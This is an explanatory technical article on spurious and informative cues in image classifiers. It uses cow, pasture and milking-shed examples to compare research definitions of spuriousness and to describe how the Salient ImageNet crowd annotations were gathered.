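# Misleading Object Cues and Informative Backgrounds in Image Classifier Failures

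## Two questions to ask of any cue in an image

An image classifier is a program that takes in a photograph and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cow", "horse" or "tractor". Developers train the program, usually a neural network, on photographs that people have already labelled, rather than writing the rules themselves. A training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers match those labels as often as possible. A very accurate classifier can still mislabel pictures that people would find easy, often because of the cues it learned to use. A cue is any visual pattern in an image that a classifier can use to predict the label (papers often say "feature"). Horns and grass are both cues for "cow".

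A developer who wants to fix a classifier's error needs to ask both where a cue lies in the image and whether the classifier should rely on it. These are separate questions, because a pattern on the animal can mislead a classifier and a pattern in the scenery can be sound evidence. Many datasets and methods are built on the assumption that cues on the animal are good evidence and cues in the scenery are bad, which is true in many cases but not all.

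### What a classifier learns from labelled photographs

Much of the evidence on this subject comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version that became the field's standard test. Its photographs come from Flickr and other search engines, and each has exactly one label, drawn from 1,000 object categories. According to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), accuracy on ImageNet, the share of pictures for which the classifier's top guess matches the label, is still the most commonly reported figure in visual recognition.

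One label describes only part of what most photographs show. Volkov and colleagues asked trained annotators to relabel ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing. A third of the images showed objects from more than one of the 1,000 classes, and about 12% of the original labels were wrong. One photograph labeled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk, a hooded sweatshirt and a mobile phone. The search query that found a picture usually determined which object became its label. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) describes a photograph from the class "tench", a kind of fish, in which a person poses proudly with the catch. ImageNet has no class for "angler" or "person".

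The label also doesn't include the object's location, so the training algorithm isn't told which pixels in a "tench" image show the fish and which show the fisherman. In 2011, the organisers of the ImageNet competition added a separate task in which the program must also draw a box around the object. They wanted to know whether it had learned the object's own appearance or merely its context, which plain classification doesn't check.

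Training reduces errors on the training photographs, and a network can learn any pattern that helps it do so. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which most photographs of cows show green pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts. A network can then classify most of the photographs correctly by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels.

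In a toy version of the same problem, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three cues separate the two correctly: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network learned location. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but dropped to random guessing when the shapes moved elsewhere. A person would have gone by shape, but nothing in the training pictures makes shape the better rule. The most common error measure also encourages a network to stop learning once it has found one simple predictor.

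A network can learn the quirks of the labels in the same way. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports how several models scored on 31,250 ImageNet pictures against both the original labels and corrected ones. The corrected scoring accepts any valid label for a picture with several objects, so scores ought to rise. GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI, rose from 76.4% to 82.4%. EVA-02, a network trained extensively on ImageNet itself, stayed at about 90%. The most likely explanation is that EVA-02 had learned to reproduce the quirks of the original labels, including their mistakes.

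Geirhos and colleagues use the term "shortcut" for a rule, like the star-and-moon network's, that works on the training data and on ordinary test data but fails when conditions change. Such a change is called a distribution shift, a difference between the images in a model's training set and those it is later used on. Ordinary tests miss shortcuts because developers usually make the test set by setting aside a random part of the same collection, so it contains the same coincidences. Collecting more photographs does not help much when the coincidence is a fact about the world, such as that cows mostly stand on grass.

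A classifier that has learned to recognize cows by grass will make two kinds of error. It will miss a cow on a beach, which is a false negative, and label an empty meadow "cow", which is a false positive. Geirhos and colleagues mention a similar false positive, in which a network may label green hills with no animals as a "herd of grazing sheep". The beach example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which opens with a figure of a commercial tagging service missing a cow on a beach, but the paper's own experiments used wildlife photographs from automatic cameras.

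Current models still use the background to classify objects. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) used masks, which mark the pixels belonging to a region, to separate objects from their backgrounds in ImageNet photographs. When they put the cut-out objects on plain black, white or noisy backgrounds, accuracy fell by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points. When they instead erased the object and filled the gap with plausible scenery, six representative models still predicted the missing object's class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. About a quarter of the wrong predictions were among the 25 classes most similar to the correct one.

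These figures measure how much the models use the background, but not whether they are wrong to use it. We would expect a drop of 12 to 16 points from a classifier that relies on coincidences, and also from one that uses context sensibly.

### Where the cue is, and whether to rely on it

A cue can be in one of three places. An object-internal cue is a part or property of the labelled object, such as a horn or coat colour. A co-occurring object is a separate thing that often appears with the labelled object, either attached to it (a collar) or beside it (a feeding trough). A background cue is part of the scene around the object, such as water, grass or a room. The surroundings are everything in the image except the labelled object, so they include both co-occurring objects and the background.

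Misleading cues can come from other objects in the image, from the background, or from the object itself. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), a study of models that take both pictures and text, sorts 124 misleading correlations into categories. Some involve co-occurring objects, as when a model describes a person who is only walking with ski poles as skiing. Others involve the background, as when a model describes a person as wet because there is a lake nearby. Another category covers the object's own physical properties, such as its texture or material.

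Besides masks, researchers use heatmaps to locate cues. A heatmap is an overlay that marks the image regions that most influenced a model's output or one of its internal units. If the bright area falls inside the cow's mask, the cue is probably in the cow, though heatmaps are too coarse to make this certain. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, show a heatmap that covers both a cougar and some wires. To establish that the unit was responding to the wires, they needed a second technique, which alters the image to strengthen whatever pattern the unit responds to. Similarly, a bright patch on a cow's flank does not show whether the colour or the outline mattered.

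Neither tool can determine whether the classifier should rely on the cue. That depends on what the label is supposed to mean and which images the classifier will have to handle. A spurious cue correlates with the label but should not be relied on by the classifier, though researchers use several criteria to decide which cues qualify. A background cue is informative if it is valid evidence for the label under the classifier's intended working conditions. Annotators who sort cues for datasets often merge the two questions and count everything outside the object as spurious.

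If the questions stay apart, they give a table. Take a classifier whose task is to recognise cows in photographs from many different farms.

| Where the cue is | The classifier should rely on it | The classifier should not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| In the cow | Head shape | Brown coat, when every cow in the training photographs is brown |
| In a co-occurring object | Milking machine attached to a half-hidden animal | Collar, which dogs and goats wear too |
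| In the background | Milking shed around a half-hidden animal | Pasture |

People usually overlook misleading cues on the object, such as the brown coat, and informative cues in the background, such as the milking shed. Anyone who knows only the familiar pair, head shape and pasture, will conclude that a cue's location determines whether it is informative or misleading. Bell and Wang observe that work on computer vision commonly takes the foreground to be relevant and the background to be irrelevant, and therefore spurious. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, object that recent research dismisses frequent pairings of object and background as "spurious correlations" when the background may be anything from critical to misleading. In one of their pictures, a dog can be identified only because its owners are standing nearby. In another, a cheetah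 stands in South African snow, which wrongly suggests a snow leopard.

A cow's coat is part of the cow, so any mask of the cow will include it. But if every training cow is brown, "brown" may predict the label about as well as head shape does, so nothing in training favors using the head. A classifier that relies on color could miss a black-and-white cow and label a brown horse as a cow.

Something similar has happened with real animals. *T-LEAP* (2021) describes a system that locates joints and other body points on walking cows in video. After training on ten cows, it placed the points along the spine correctly 99.2% of the time for those cows and 84.7% for cows not in the training set. The errors on the spine and lower legs occurred on cows whose coat patterns differed from all ten, such as mostly white cows. This is weaker evidence than a controlled test, because the link to coat pattern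 comes from inspecting example images and the system estimates posture rather than assigning classes. If coat pattern was the cause, removing the background would not have helped.

In the milking shed, the surroundings help. If rails and a neighbouring animal hide the head and most of the body, the visible patch of hide could belong to a cow or a horse. Milking sheds hold cows far more often than horses, so a classifier that ignored the shed would lose good evidence. People make the same inference. According to *Context in object detection* (2025), a literature review, other objects and the background help the brain identify a partly hidden object. *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context* (2025) uses the type of scene to correct a classifier's guesses about partly covered groceries and about litter.

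*Real-Time Localisation of Dorsal Anatomical Regions on Dairy Cows* (Prasad, Melvin and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that has to mark a single target cow in pictures from a camera above a rotating milking platform. Each picture shows the target in its stall together with two neighbours, seen through rails and hoses. The network was trained on whole pictures, learned from the layout of the stalls which cow was the target, and found the right one in every test picture. A simpler method that cut the cow out by its distance from the camera tended to merge neighbours that were touching. The parallel with image classifiers is partial, because the network locates a cow rather than classifying it. But the stall layout is background, and here it is part of what "the target cow" means.

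The pasture and the shed both make a cow more likely, but they differ in how much they add to what the image shows of the animal. When the animal is in full view, its head is enough to identify it, and grass adds little except the risk of errors on beaches and in empty meadows. When rails hide the head, the shed helps, but only as evidence about an animal that is partly visible. A classifier that answered "cow" from the shed alone would also do so for an empty shed.

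## What makes a cue spurious

Researchers use several standards to decide which cues a classifier should not rely on. Some researchers ask whether the cue belongs to the object. Others ask whether it adds information, whether its link with the label lasts, or what a particular classifier does with it. The grass behind a cow is spurious by nearly all of these standards, so their differences are easier to see with the cow's coat, which is part of the animal.

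Four cues for "cow" can serve as test cases: horns, a brown coat, an ear tag and a pasture. Suppose a classifier has to sort photographs of farm animals into cows, goats, horses and sheep. In its training photographs, every cow is brown and has horns, and nearly every cow wears an ear tag and stands on grass. The farms where the classifier will be used also keep black-and-white cows, hornless cows, and cows that spend the winter in a shed. These farms have horned goats and brown horses too, and some have sheep with ear tags.

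### Belonging to the object

Singla and Feizi call a visual attribute core for a class if it is "always a part of the object definition". An attribute is spurious if it is likely to occur with the object but is not part of it. One of their examples is fingers in pictures of the class "band aid", since band aids are often worn on fingers.

*Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) extended this work to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and worded the definition differently. It calls a cue core if it is essential to the class object, meaning that it is part of the object, like an otter's fur. It calls a cue spurious if it is not essential, meaning that an image can belong to the class without the cue and that the cue can occur in images of other classes.

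A cue is therefore spurious only relative to a particular class. Flowers are core for "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly". Wang and colleagues found that 63.8% of their spurious cues were core for some other class. For example, a car's metal body is spurious for "car wheel" but core for classes of car.

Wang and colleagues use "essential" and "part of the object" interchangeably, but philosophers distinguish them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Essential vs. Accidental Properties* defines an essential property, in the modal sense, as one that an object must have, and an accidental property as one that it has but could lack. Roca-Royes, in *Essential Properties and Individual Essences*, gives the example of Socrates, for whom being human is commonly thought essential, while being a philosopher plausibly is not. Sacramento State's *Phil 21 Supplemental Notes on the Essential-Accidental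 Property Distinction* defines a thing's essential properties as those it must have to be a thing of a given kind, which suits classifiers better.

By that standard, horns are an accidental part. A cow that has lost its horns is still a cow, and a black cow is as much a cow as a brown one. So a cue can lie wholly within the animal's outline and still not be essential. A cue outside the object can also be essential to it. For example, "space bar" is an ImageNet class, and the surrounding keyboard arguably makes a strip of plastic a space bar.

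If applied strictly, however, the distinction rules out almost every cue a classifier could use. Wang and colleagues give fur as an example of a core cue, but it fails their own condition that the class must require it, because a shaved otter is still an otter. Head shape fails too, because a cow with an injured head is still a cow. The Sacramento State notes tie our ability to recognise a kind to knowledge of its essential properties, but they also list features of appearance among the accidental ones, and a photograph shows only appearance. Singla and Feizi ran into the same problem in practice. When they first defined spurious attributes as those one could remove without changing the label, crowd workers called a dog's limbs spurious.

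The encyclopedia entry describes a second sense of "essential", in which a property is essential if naming it answers the question of what the object is. This sense is closer to Singla and Feizi's phrase "object definition", and injured cows are less of a problem for it. A brown coat is still not core, because "brown" is not an adequate answer to the question of what a cow is.

*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, classifies cues differently again. It lists "background, texture, and secondary objects" as non-essential, grouping texture, which is often a property of the object itself, with the background. It formally defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label and occurs with more than one label. This is puzzling if taken literally, because an attribute that correlates with the label in some set of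 images predicts it there, at least to a degree. "Non-predictive" could mean that the attribute predicts nothing beyond what the core cues already predict, or that it stops predicting when conditions change. Each reading has its own formal definition.

### Adding nothing to the core cues

In an appendix, Singla and Feizi give a more formal definition, for which they borrow a graph from Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. Let L be the label, C the core cues and S the spurious cue. The graph has one arrow from C to L and another from C to S, with no arrow between L and S. It implies that L and S are independent once C is known:

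P(L | C, S) = P(L | C)

Anyone who already knows the core cues C learns nothing more about the label L from the spurious cue S. If the core cues are unknown, S helps predict L, because both depend on C. Singla and Feizi connect this with Reichenbach's common cause principle. Under this principle, if two things are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause, and the correlation disappears among cases where that cause is the same.

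This works well at first for the pasture. Across all the photographs, grass makes the label "cow" more likely. But among photographs that clearly show a cow's or a horse's head, the label matches the head whether or not there is grass.

The arrow from C to S is harder to take literally, since a cow's head does not cause the grass under its feet. The cow is on grass because a farmer put it there, and the graph does not include the farmer. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their formal definition is incomplete for this kind of reason, because in practice there may be other confounding factors that the graph leaves out.

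A more serious limitation is that the formula cannot identify the core cues, C. Someone has to list them before it can sort the rest. If C contains only the shape of a cow's head, horns and coat colour both count as spurious, because the head shape is enough to determine the label. If C contains the horns, they are never tested.

Whether a cue is spurious also depends on how much information the core cues give about the label. In Khani and Liang's version, the core cues determine the label completely, so a spurious cue adds no information. Khani and Liang note that earlier work dealt with core features that are noisy or not expressive enough, where even the best possible model needs the spurious ones. The half-hidden cow in the milking shed is such a case. The shed changes the probability of "cow", so the equation no longer holds.

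Even where the equation holds, removing the spurious cue doesn't always improve a classifier. Khani and Liang show this with a model that learns a rule from a single example. The true rule is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are core features, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂ for a constant α. In the training example, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so s is 1 and y is 2. The training method picks the smallest weights that fit this example.

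Without s, the model puts a weight of 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂, since the example contains no information about z₂. With s, it can fit the example using smaller weights, 1 on z₁ and 1 on s. Because s contains αz₂, the model's predictions are then 2z₁ + αz₂. The correct weight on z₂ is 2, so using s brings the model closer to the true rule when α is between 0 and 4, and takes it further away when α is, say, −2. A spurious feature adds no information for someone who knows both the core features and the rule, but it may make a model more or less accurate if the model has seen too few examples to learn the rule.

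### Holding when conditions change

Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in future "in the same manner as it held in the past". To make this testable, they divide the training data into environments, such as countries or measuring conditions, and look for rules that work equally well in all of them. In their example, 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pastures, compared with 90% from another. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries but varies between them, so a classifier that has to work in new places should discard it.

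The formal condition runs in the opposite direction, from cue to label. A set of cues is invariant if a single classifier based on those cues is optimal in every environment. With the usual error measures, this means that images with the same cues must have the same average label in every environment.

As a hypothetical example, suppose each country supplies equally many cows and camels, and 10% of camels everywhere stand on grass. A picture with grass then shows a cow 89% of the time in the first country and 90% in the second, which is nearly the same. Without grass, the figures are 18% and 10%, a larger difference. In a third country where only 10% of cows stand on grass, a picture with grass is as likely to show a camel as a cow, so grass doesn't help distinguish them. A developer with data from only the first two countries might well conclude that grass was a fairly stable cue.

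This definition does not depend on where the cue is in the image. The share of brown animals that are cows depends on which breeds a farm keeps and how many brown horses it has, so a brown coat can be as unstable a cue as a pasture in the background.

### Depending on what the classifier does

The definitions so far concern images and labels, and one could apply them before training any classifier. Two others cannot do without one.

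*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) defines a shortcut only relative to another feature and a given model. The definition covers two-class problems with two-valued features. A feature is core if any two images share its value exactly when they share a label. Li and colleagues look at pairs of images on which two features conflict to see whether one is a shortcut relative to the other.

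A model that classifies cows and horses might label every brown animal "cow" and every other animal "horse". Here, coat colour is the suspected shortcut and head shape is the core feature.

- Some pairs differ in coat but agree in head shape, such as a brown cow and a black-and-white cow. The score for these pairs is the share to which the model gives the same answer, minus the share that really have the same label. This model gives every such pair different answers although the labels match, so the score is 0 − 1 = −1.
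- Other pairs agree in coat but differ in head shape, such as a brown cow and a brown horse. The model gives both the same answer although the labels differ, so the score is 1 − 0 = 1.

Coat colour is a shortcut relative to head shape if the first score is lower than the second. The shortcut bias is half the difference between the two scores, and here it reaches its maximum of 1. A model that classifies by head shape scores 0 on both sets of pairs, so coat colour is not a shortcut for that model, no matter how strongly colour correlates with the label in the training photographs.

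Li and colleagues prove that a core feature is never a shortcut relative to any other feature. They also prove that if a core feature exists, every model with accuracy above 0% but below 100% has some shortcut relative to it. However, a model's own answers, treated as a feature, meet the definition of a shortcut unless the model gives every image the same answer. The second result therefore does not guarantee a visible pattern that someone could identify.

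*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) instead uses sets of images to distinguish three grades of cue. Let Cₖ be the set of all images that contain an object of class k, and S the set of all images that contain the cue.

- The cue is correlated with the class when Cₖ ∩ S and S \ Cₖ both contain images. The cue sometimes appears with the object and sometimes without it. Neuhaus and colleagues add in words that the two should appear together frequently.
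- A correlated cue becomes spurious when the classifier picks it up as a feature of the class.
- A spurious cue is harmful when it is enough by itself to trigger the class prediction, with no object of that class in the image.

On this account, not every spurious cue is immediately harmful. Neuhaus and colleagues note that people also use context to become more confident in a decision. A feeder is a spurious cue if detecting it makes a classifier slightly more confident in the label "hummingbird", and it becomes harmful if the classifier labels an empty feeder "hummingbird".

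The empty feeder is what they call a spurious class extension. The classifier ought to predict class k only on Cₖ, but it predicts it on all of Cₖ ∪ S. About 15% of the "hummingbird" training images show a bird feeder and another 15% show part of one, while no other class in the training set has hummingbird feeders. This type of error does not necessarily lower accuracy on the ordinary test set, so developers may discover it only after release.

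The other harmful type is a spurious shared feature, a cue that occurs with two classes but appears in more training images of one. Water jets occur with both fireboats and fountains. If more of the fireboat images contain jets, the classifier associates jets with fireboats and labels a fountain "fireboat". One cue can do harm in both ways. For example, parts of a hummingbird feeder imitate flowers, which appear with both hummingbirds and bees. Neuhaus and colleagues show that classifiers label some photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird".

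These set definitions allow a cue to be part of the object itself. Goats have horns, so some images show horns but no cow, and horns qualify as a correlated cue for "cow". They become spurious once a classifier uses them, and harmful if a goat's horns are enough to make it predict "cow". In practice, Neuhaus and colleagues searched for objects that do not belong to the class, so their formal definition is broader than their search.

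### The four cues compared

The table applies each definition to the farm classifier. Two of the definitions need a list of core cues or a feature for comparison, and for those the table uses head shape as the core cue.

| A cue is spurious if... | Horns | Brown coat | Ear tag | Pasture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it is not part of the object (Singla and Feizi) | Core | Core | Spurious | Spurious |
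| the class does not require it and other classes can have it (Wang and colleagues) | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious |
| it adds nothing once the core cues are known (Khani and Liang's graph) | Spurious if the head is in view | Spurious if the head is in view | Spurious if the head is in view | Spurious if the head is in view |
| its link with the label is unstable (Arjovsky and colleagues) | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious, unless only cattle wear tags | Spurious |
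| the model relies on it wrongly, compared with head shape (Li and colleagues) | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |
| it also occurs without the class, and the classifier uses it (Neuhaus and colleagues) | Spurious once used | Spurious once used | Spurious once used | Spurious once used |

The rows differ most on the horns and the brown coat, which count as core only in the first row, and only if its definition is read loosely. Read literally, "always a part of the object definition" excludes both, because many cows have no horns and many are not brown. Both cues count as core if the test is whether the highlighted region is on the animal, which is roughly what Singla and Feizi asked their crowd workers. A developer who uses that test will find no spurious cue behind a classifier's failure to recognise a black-and-white cow.

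A yes-or-no definition doesn't distinguish well between horns and coat colour, which get the same result in every row. On these farms, horns at least rule out a horse, while a brown coat rules out nothing. A classifier that misses hornless cows relies too heavily on a real part of the animal (an overemphasised feature), whereas one that uses coat colour has learned a pattern that comes from which cows happened to be photographed.

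Whether an ear tag is spurious can depend on farming rules. If every country required tags on cattle and on no other animal, a tag would be a far more dependable sign of a cow than a brown coat. It would then no longer be spurious under Arjovsky and colleagues' definition, but it would still be spurious under Singla and Feizi's, because a tag is a separate object from the cow. The entries in the third row depend on the photograph. When a rail hides the cow's head, any of the four cues may carry information that the visible core cues do not.

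In the last two rows, the answer depends on the classifier, so annotators need a model to test before they can mark shortcuts in Li and colleagues' sense or harmful cues in Neuhaus and colleagues' sense. They can mark parts and non-parts before anyone trains a model.

### What researchers mean by the word

Statisticians have an older and simpler definition, in which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal but arises by chance or through a third variable that influences both things. To see how far machine-learning researchers follow this definition, Bell and Wang searched an academic database. They found 713 papers that mention "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" or "shortcut", have at least one citation and are free to read.

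They drew 200 of these at random and kept 49 after discarding the irrelevant and low-quality ones. They added another 16 from the bibliographies. Both authors read all 65 papers independently, compared their interpretations and agreed on a set of categories. They then screened the remaining 513 papers with a research assistant, applied the same categories and kept 222 more, for a total of 287.

Only 12 of the 287 papers, or 4%, relied on causal definitions. Most used one or more of four other justifications, which Bell and Wang call pragmatic frames:

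| Frame | Share of papers | What it asks of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | 44% | Use correlations that carry over to unseen data |
| Relevance | 36% | Use correlations that are relevant to the task |
| Harmfulness | 28% | Avoid correlations that are socially or ethically harmful |
| Human-likeness | 18% | Use the correlations a person would use for the same task |

The shares total more than 100% because one paper can use several frames. The shares cover machine learning as a whole, including work on text, so the proportions in image classification alone may differ. Bell and Wang were open to new categories in the second round and found none, but by then they already had the four frames in mind. The finding that almost no papers use a causal definition is more reliable, because a paper that relies on one is fairly easy to recognise.

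The generalisability and harmfulness frames can conflict. Online abuse is disproportionately aimed at minorities, so in many comment datasets the mention of a minority group is a real and stable sign of abuse. A filter may use this cue under the generalisability frame. It should not under the harmfulness frame, because it will also block harmless comments in which people mention their own identity.

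Each frame also leaves something unspecified. Researchers who appeal to generalisability rarely specify which new data they mean. Bell and Wang argue that this cannot be all possible data, because every correlation fails in some imaginable data and would therefore count as spurious. Human-likeness depends on which humans are the standard, since some findings about visual perception differ considerably between societies.

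Bell and Wang conclude that whether a cue is spurious usually seems to depend on what the developer or user intends and expects, and only rarely on the data itself.

### How much depends on the developer

If a cue is spurious only relative to a task, two developers can look at the same photographs and the same classifier, disagree about whether brown is a spurious cue, and both be correct. For example, one might want to count the cows on a single farm where all the cattle are brown, while the other wants to find cows anywhere in the country. The "spurious" labels in a dataset would then reflect someone's judgment about a particular task, and a developer with a different task would have to check them before using them to judge a model.

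A defender of causal definitions can reply that a survey of usage shows how researchers use the term but not what spuriousness is. Causes are hard to establish from photographs, which would explain why few researchers try.

The defender can better argue that many of the other 96% may be describing an effect of causation without using the word. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the connection with a small system in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. Y equals X₁ plus random noise with variance σ², and X₂ equals Y plus noise with variance 1. A model that predicts Y from X₁ alone should give X₁ a weight of 1, whatever the value of σ². A model that uses both should give X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). These weights are 0.09 and 0.91 when σ² is 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 when σ² is 20.

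Ordinary training thus produces a model that relies almost entirely on X₂, which is an effect of Y, the variable the model is supposed to predict. If someone sets X₂ to a million, the model's predictions become absurd, while the rule that uses only X₁ works as before. More generally, Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor is invariant under all valid interventions if and only if it uses only the direct causes of Y. An intervention is valid, roughly, if it doesn't change how Y depends on its causes. The defender can therefore say that a model should cope with any new data that valid interventions can produce. On this view, the failure to generalise that 44% of papers describe is a symptom of the missing causal link.

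This reply works well for the small system but is hard to apply to cows. If the label stands for the animal's species, the shape of its head is an effect of being a cow, just as its horns and coat are. All of these are in the position of X₂, so a classifier restricted to direct causes could not use even the head. If the label stands for an annotator's answer, whatever the annotator saw is a cause of it. That includes the head, but also the pasture, if the annotator used it to identify a brown shape in the distance. Someone has to decide what "cow" stands for before applying the causal definition. Arjovsky and colleagues themselves call a causal graph over pixels an awkward assumption, and they treat invariance as a stand-in for causes they cannot observe directly.

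Knowing whether a correlation is causal also does not settle whether a model should use it. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night. Both depend on the phase of the moon and neither causes the other, so their correlation is spurious by the statistical definition. But the correlation is stable, and a model that predicted the tides from the brightness of the night might do fairly well.

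Still, "in the eye of the beholder" is stronger than the argument supports, at least for generalisability, the most common frame. The developer chooses what the label means and where the classifier will work, but can then be wrong about whether grass is a reliable sign of a cow there. Likewise, coat colour is a reliable cue for the farmer whose cattle are all brown, but only until a black-and-white cow joins the herd. Harmfulness is different, because more data on how often abusive comments mention minorities will not settle whether a filter ought to use the connection.

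## How annotators decide whether a cue belongs to the object

People can mark whether a cue is on an object without knowing where the classifier will be used. Several studies of spurious cues build on Salient ImageNet, a set of such annotations. To create it, Singla and Feizi asked crowd workers about the patterns a network uses to recognise each class. Later researchers extended the procedure to more classes, made its criteria stricter, or gave most of the work to a language model. In every version, only a cue outside the object can be marked as spurious.

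### Choosing which cues to show

Singla and Feizi took the cues from a network trained on ImageNet rather than having the workers search the photographs for them. The network's second-to-last layer has 2,048 units, and each unit produces a number, its activation, for every image. For each class, the final layer multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. A unit that is active mainly on images containing wires is in effect a wire detector.

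It is hard to tell what a unit in an ordinary network detects, because people often can't see the change when researchers alter an image to raise the unit's activation. Singla and Feizi used an adversarially trained network, which was trained partly on images altered slightly to make it fail. In such a network, altering an image to raise a unit's activation usually strengthens a pattern that people can recognise.

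Nobody could inspect all 2,048 units for every class, so Singla and Feizi ranked them:

importance of unit j for class i = (average activation of j) × (weight from j to i)

A unit's importance for class i is its average activation over the training images that the network assigns to that class, multiplied by its weight for the class. Because the class score is a sum of such products, the importance is the unit's average contribution to the score. For example, a unit with an average activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.0, so it ranks above a unit with an average activation of 0.3 and a weight of 2, which contributes 0.6. Singla and Feizi kept the top five units for each class.

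An earlier method instead picked units whose activation was related to the network's errors. It was dropped because a network can use a spurious cue and still classify every image correctly, leaving no errors to reveal the cue.

To save money, the researchers studied 232 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which gave 1,160 pairs of a class and a unit. They chose the classes on which two networks did especially well or badly, so the results are not an estimate for the whole dataset.

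### What the workers saw and answered

Each task had two panels. One showed the five images that most activated the unit, a heatmap for each, and a version of each altered to amplify the pattern. The other gave the class's name, a definition, a broader category, links to Wikipedia and three example photographs.

Workers then judged whether the highlighted pattern was part of the main object, part of a separate object, or in the background. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and gave a reason. Five workers answered each task. A cue counted as core if at least three chose "main object" and as spurious otherwise.

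The instructions included examples of each answer. A cougar's nose is part of the main object, wires in front of a cougar are a separate object, and water behind an albatross is background. The line between a separate object and background is not sharp, even in these examples. Flowers are background for a bee but a separate object for a groom.

Disagreement about whether a cue is background or a separate object usually makes no difference, because both answers count towards "spurious". The project's website publishes individual votes. For Salient ImageNet's *feature 341*, four workers called the water around an American coot background and one called it a separate object, so the feature received five votes for "spurious".

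Counting "background" and "separate object" together as spurious can also decide the outcome. Wang and colleagues reproduce the votes on a unit for the Alpine ibex, a wild goat. Two workers answered "main object", and one of them mentioned the animal's leg and head. Two answered "background" and one answered "separate object", and two of these three mentioned the mountain. No answer had a majority, but the cue was labeled spurious by three votes to two. The workers saw the same heatmaps but disagreed about whether the highlighted pattern was the goat or the mountain behind it.

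### The dog's limbs

Workers' answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. In the first trials, they had to judge whether an attribute could be removed without changing the label, so they called a dog's limbs spurious. This was a correct answer to that question, since people can still recognise a dog without its limbs.

Singla and Feizi changed the test to whether the attribute is part of the object's definition, so limbs counted as core attributes. The questionnaire used even simpler wording. One of its three answers was that the focus is on "some part of the main object".

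Taking a majority of five votes does not protect against a misleading instruction. If each worker independently made a mistake on 20% of tasks, the majority would be wrong on only about 6%. But workers who read the same instruction will tend to make the same mistake, and adding more of them will not help.

### How far the workers agreed

Workers judged 160 of the 1,160 cues (14%) spurious and the other 1,000 core. Of the 232 classes, 93 had at least one spurious cue. Spurious cues were more common among the fourth- and fifth-ranked units than among higher-ranked ones, so Singla and Feizi suggest that a thorough search may need more than five units per class.

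They also checked whether a judgment based on five images would hold for others. For each spurious cue, they took the 65 training images of the class that activated the unit most. In a second study, workers compared the five images with the highest activations in this set to the five with the lowest, and said whether the heatmaps highlighted the same thing. Most workers said they did for 152 of the 160 cues (95%).

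This result shows that the units respond to the same pattern across many images. It does not measure agreement about what is spurious, or show that the first group of workers put the pattern in the right category. The published votes are better evidence of whether they did.

Some cases were easy. In Salient ImageNet, all five workers called the people in a tub a separate object (*feature 1308*). For an ice cream cue (*feature 307*), workers voted four to one for "main object", and the dissenter explained only, "I think its correct". The vote on a ladle (*feature 507*) was also four to one, but two of the workers rated their confidence at only 2, and one said the case was not easy.

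Workers sometimes voted unanimously but described the images differently. All five placed Salient ImageNet's *feature 1042* on the main object, a hook, although one noticed highlighted parts in the background and another said the focus was on a chain. All five placed *feature 1468* in the background of pictures of an oystercatcher, a shore bird, although one added that some heatmaps fell on the animal and another called the bird an albatross, perhaps because the instructions used one as an example. These few pages suggest that workers usually agreed on the category, sometimes without having seen quite the same thing, but they are not a random sample and can't be used to estimate an agreement rate.

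Most workers seem to have relied on the heatmaps. In their explanations, they used "highlighted" more than 1,200 times and "amplified", the word for the altered images, only 29 times. The instructions encouraged this, since workers needed the amplified images only when the red area covered several objects. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that the method may miss spurious signals with no particular location, such as a person's gender or race.

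### Cases on the boundary

An object's outline does not always determine what belongs to it. A baby in a bassinet, a small bed for infants, is inside the bed's outline, but annotators were told to treat the baby as a separate object. This is reasonable, because an empty bassinet is still a bassinet. One worker applied this example to the people in the tub, explaining that they were like the baby in the crib. The examples made the answers more consistent, so some of the agreement came from the instructions.

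Graffiti on a freight car is harder to classify. It is on the car's surface, so any mask of the car will include it, but it counts as a separate object under the instructions, presumably because somebody added it to a finished car. Factory paint would presumably count as part of the car. A heatmap could look much the same for both, so to tell them apart a worker has to know or guess how the paint got there.

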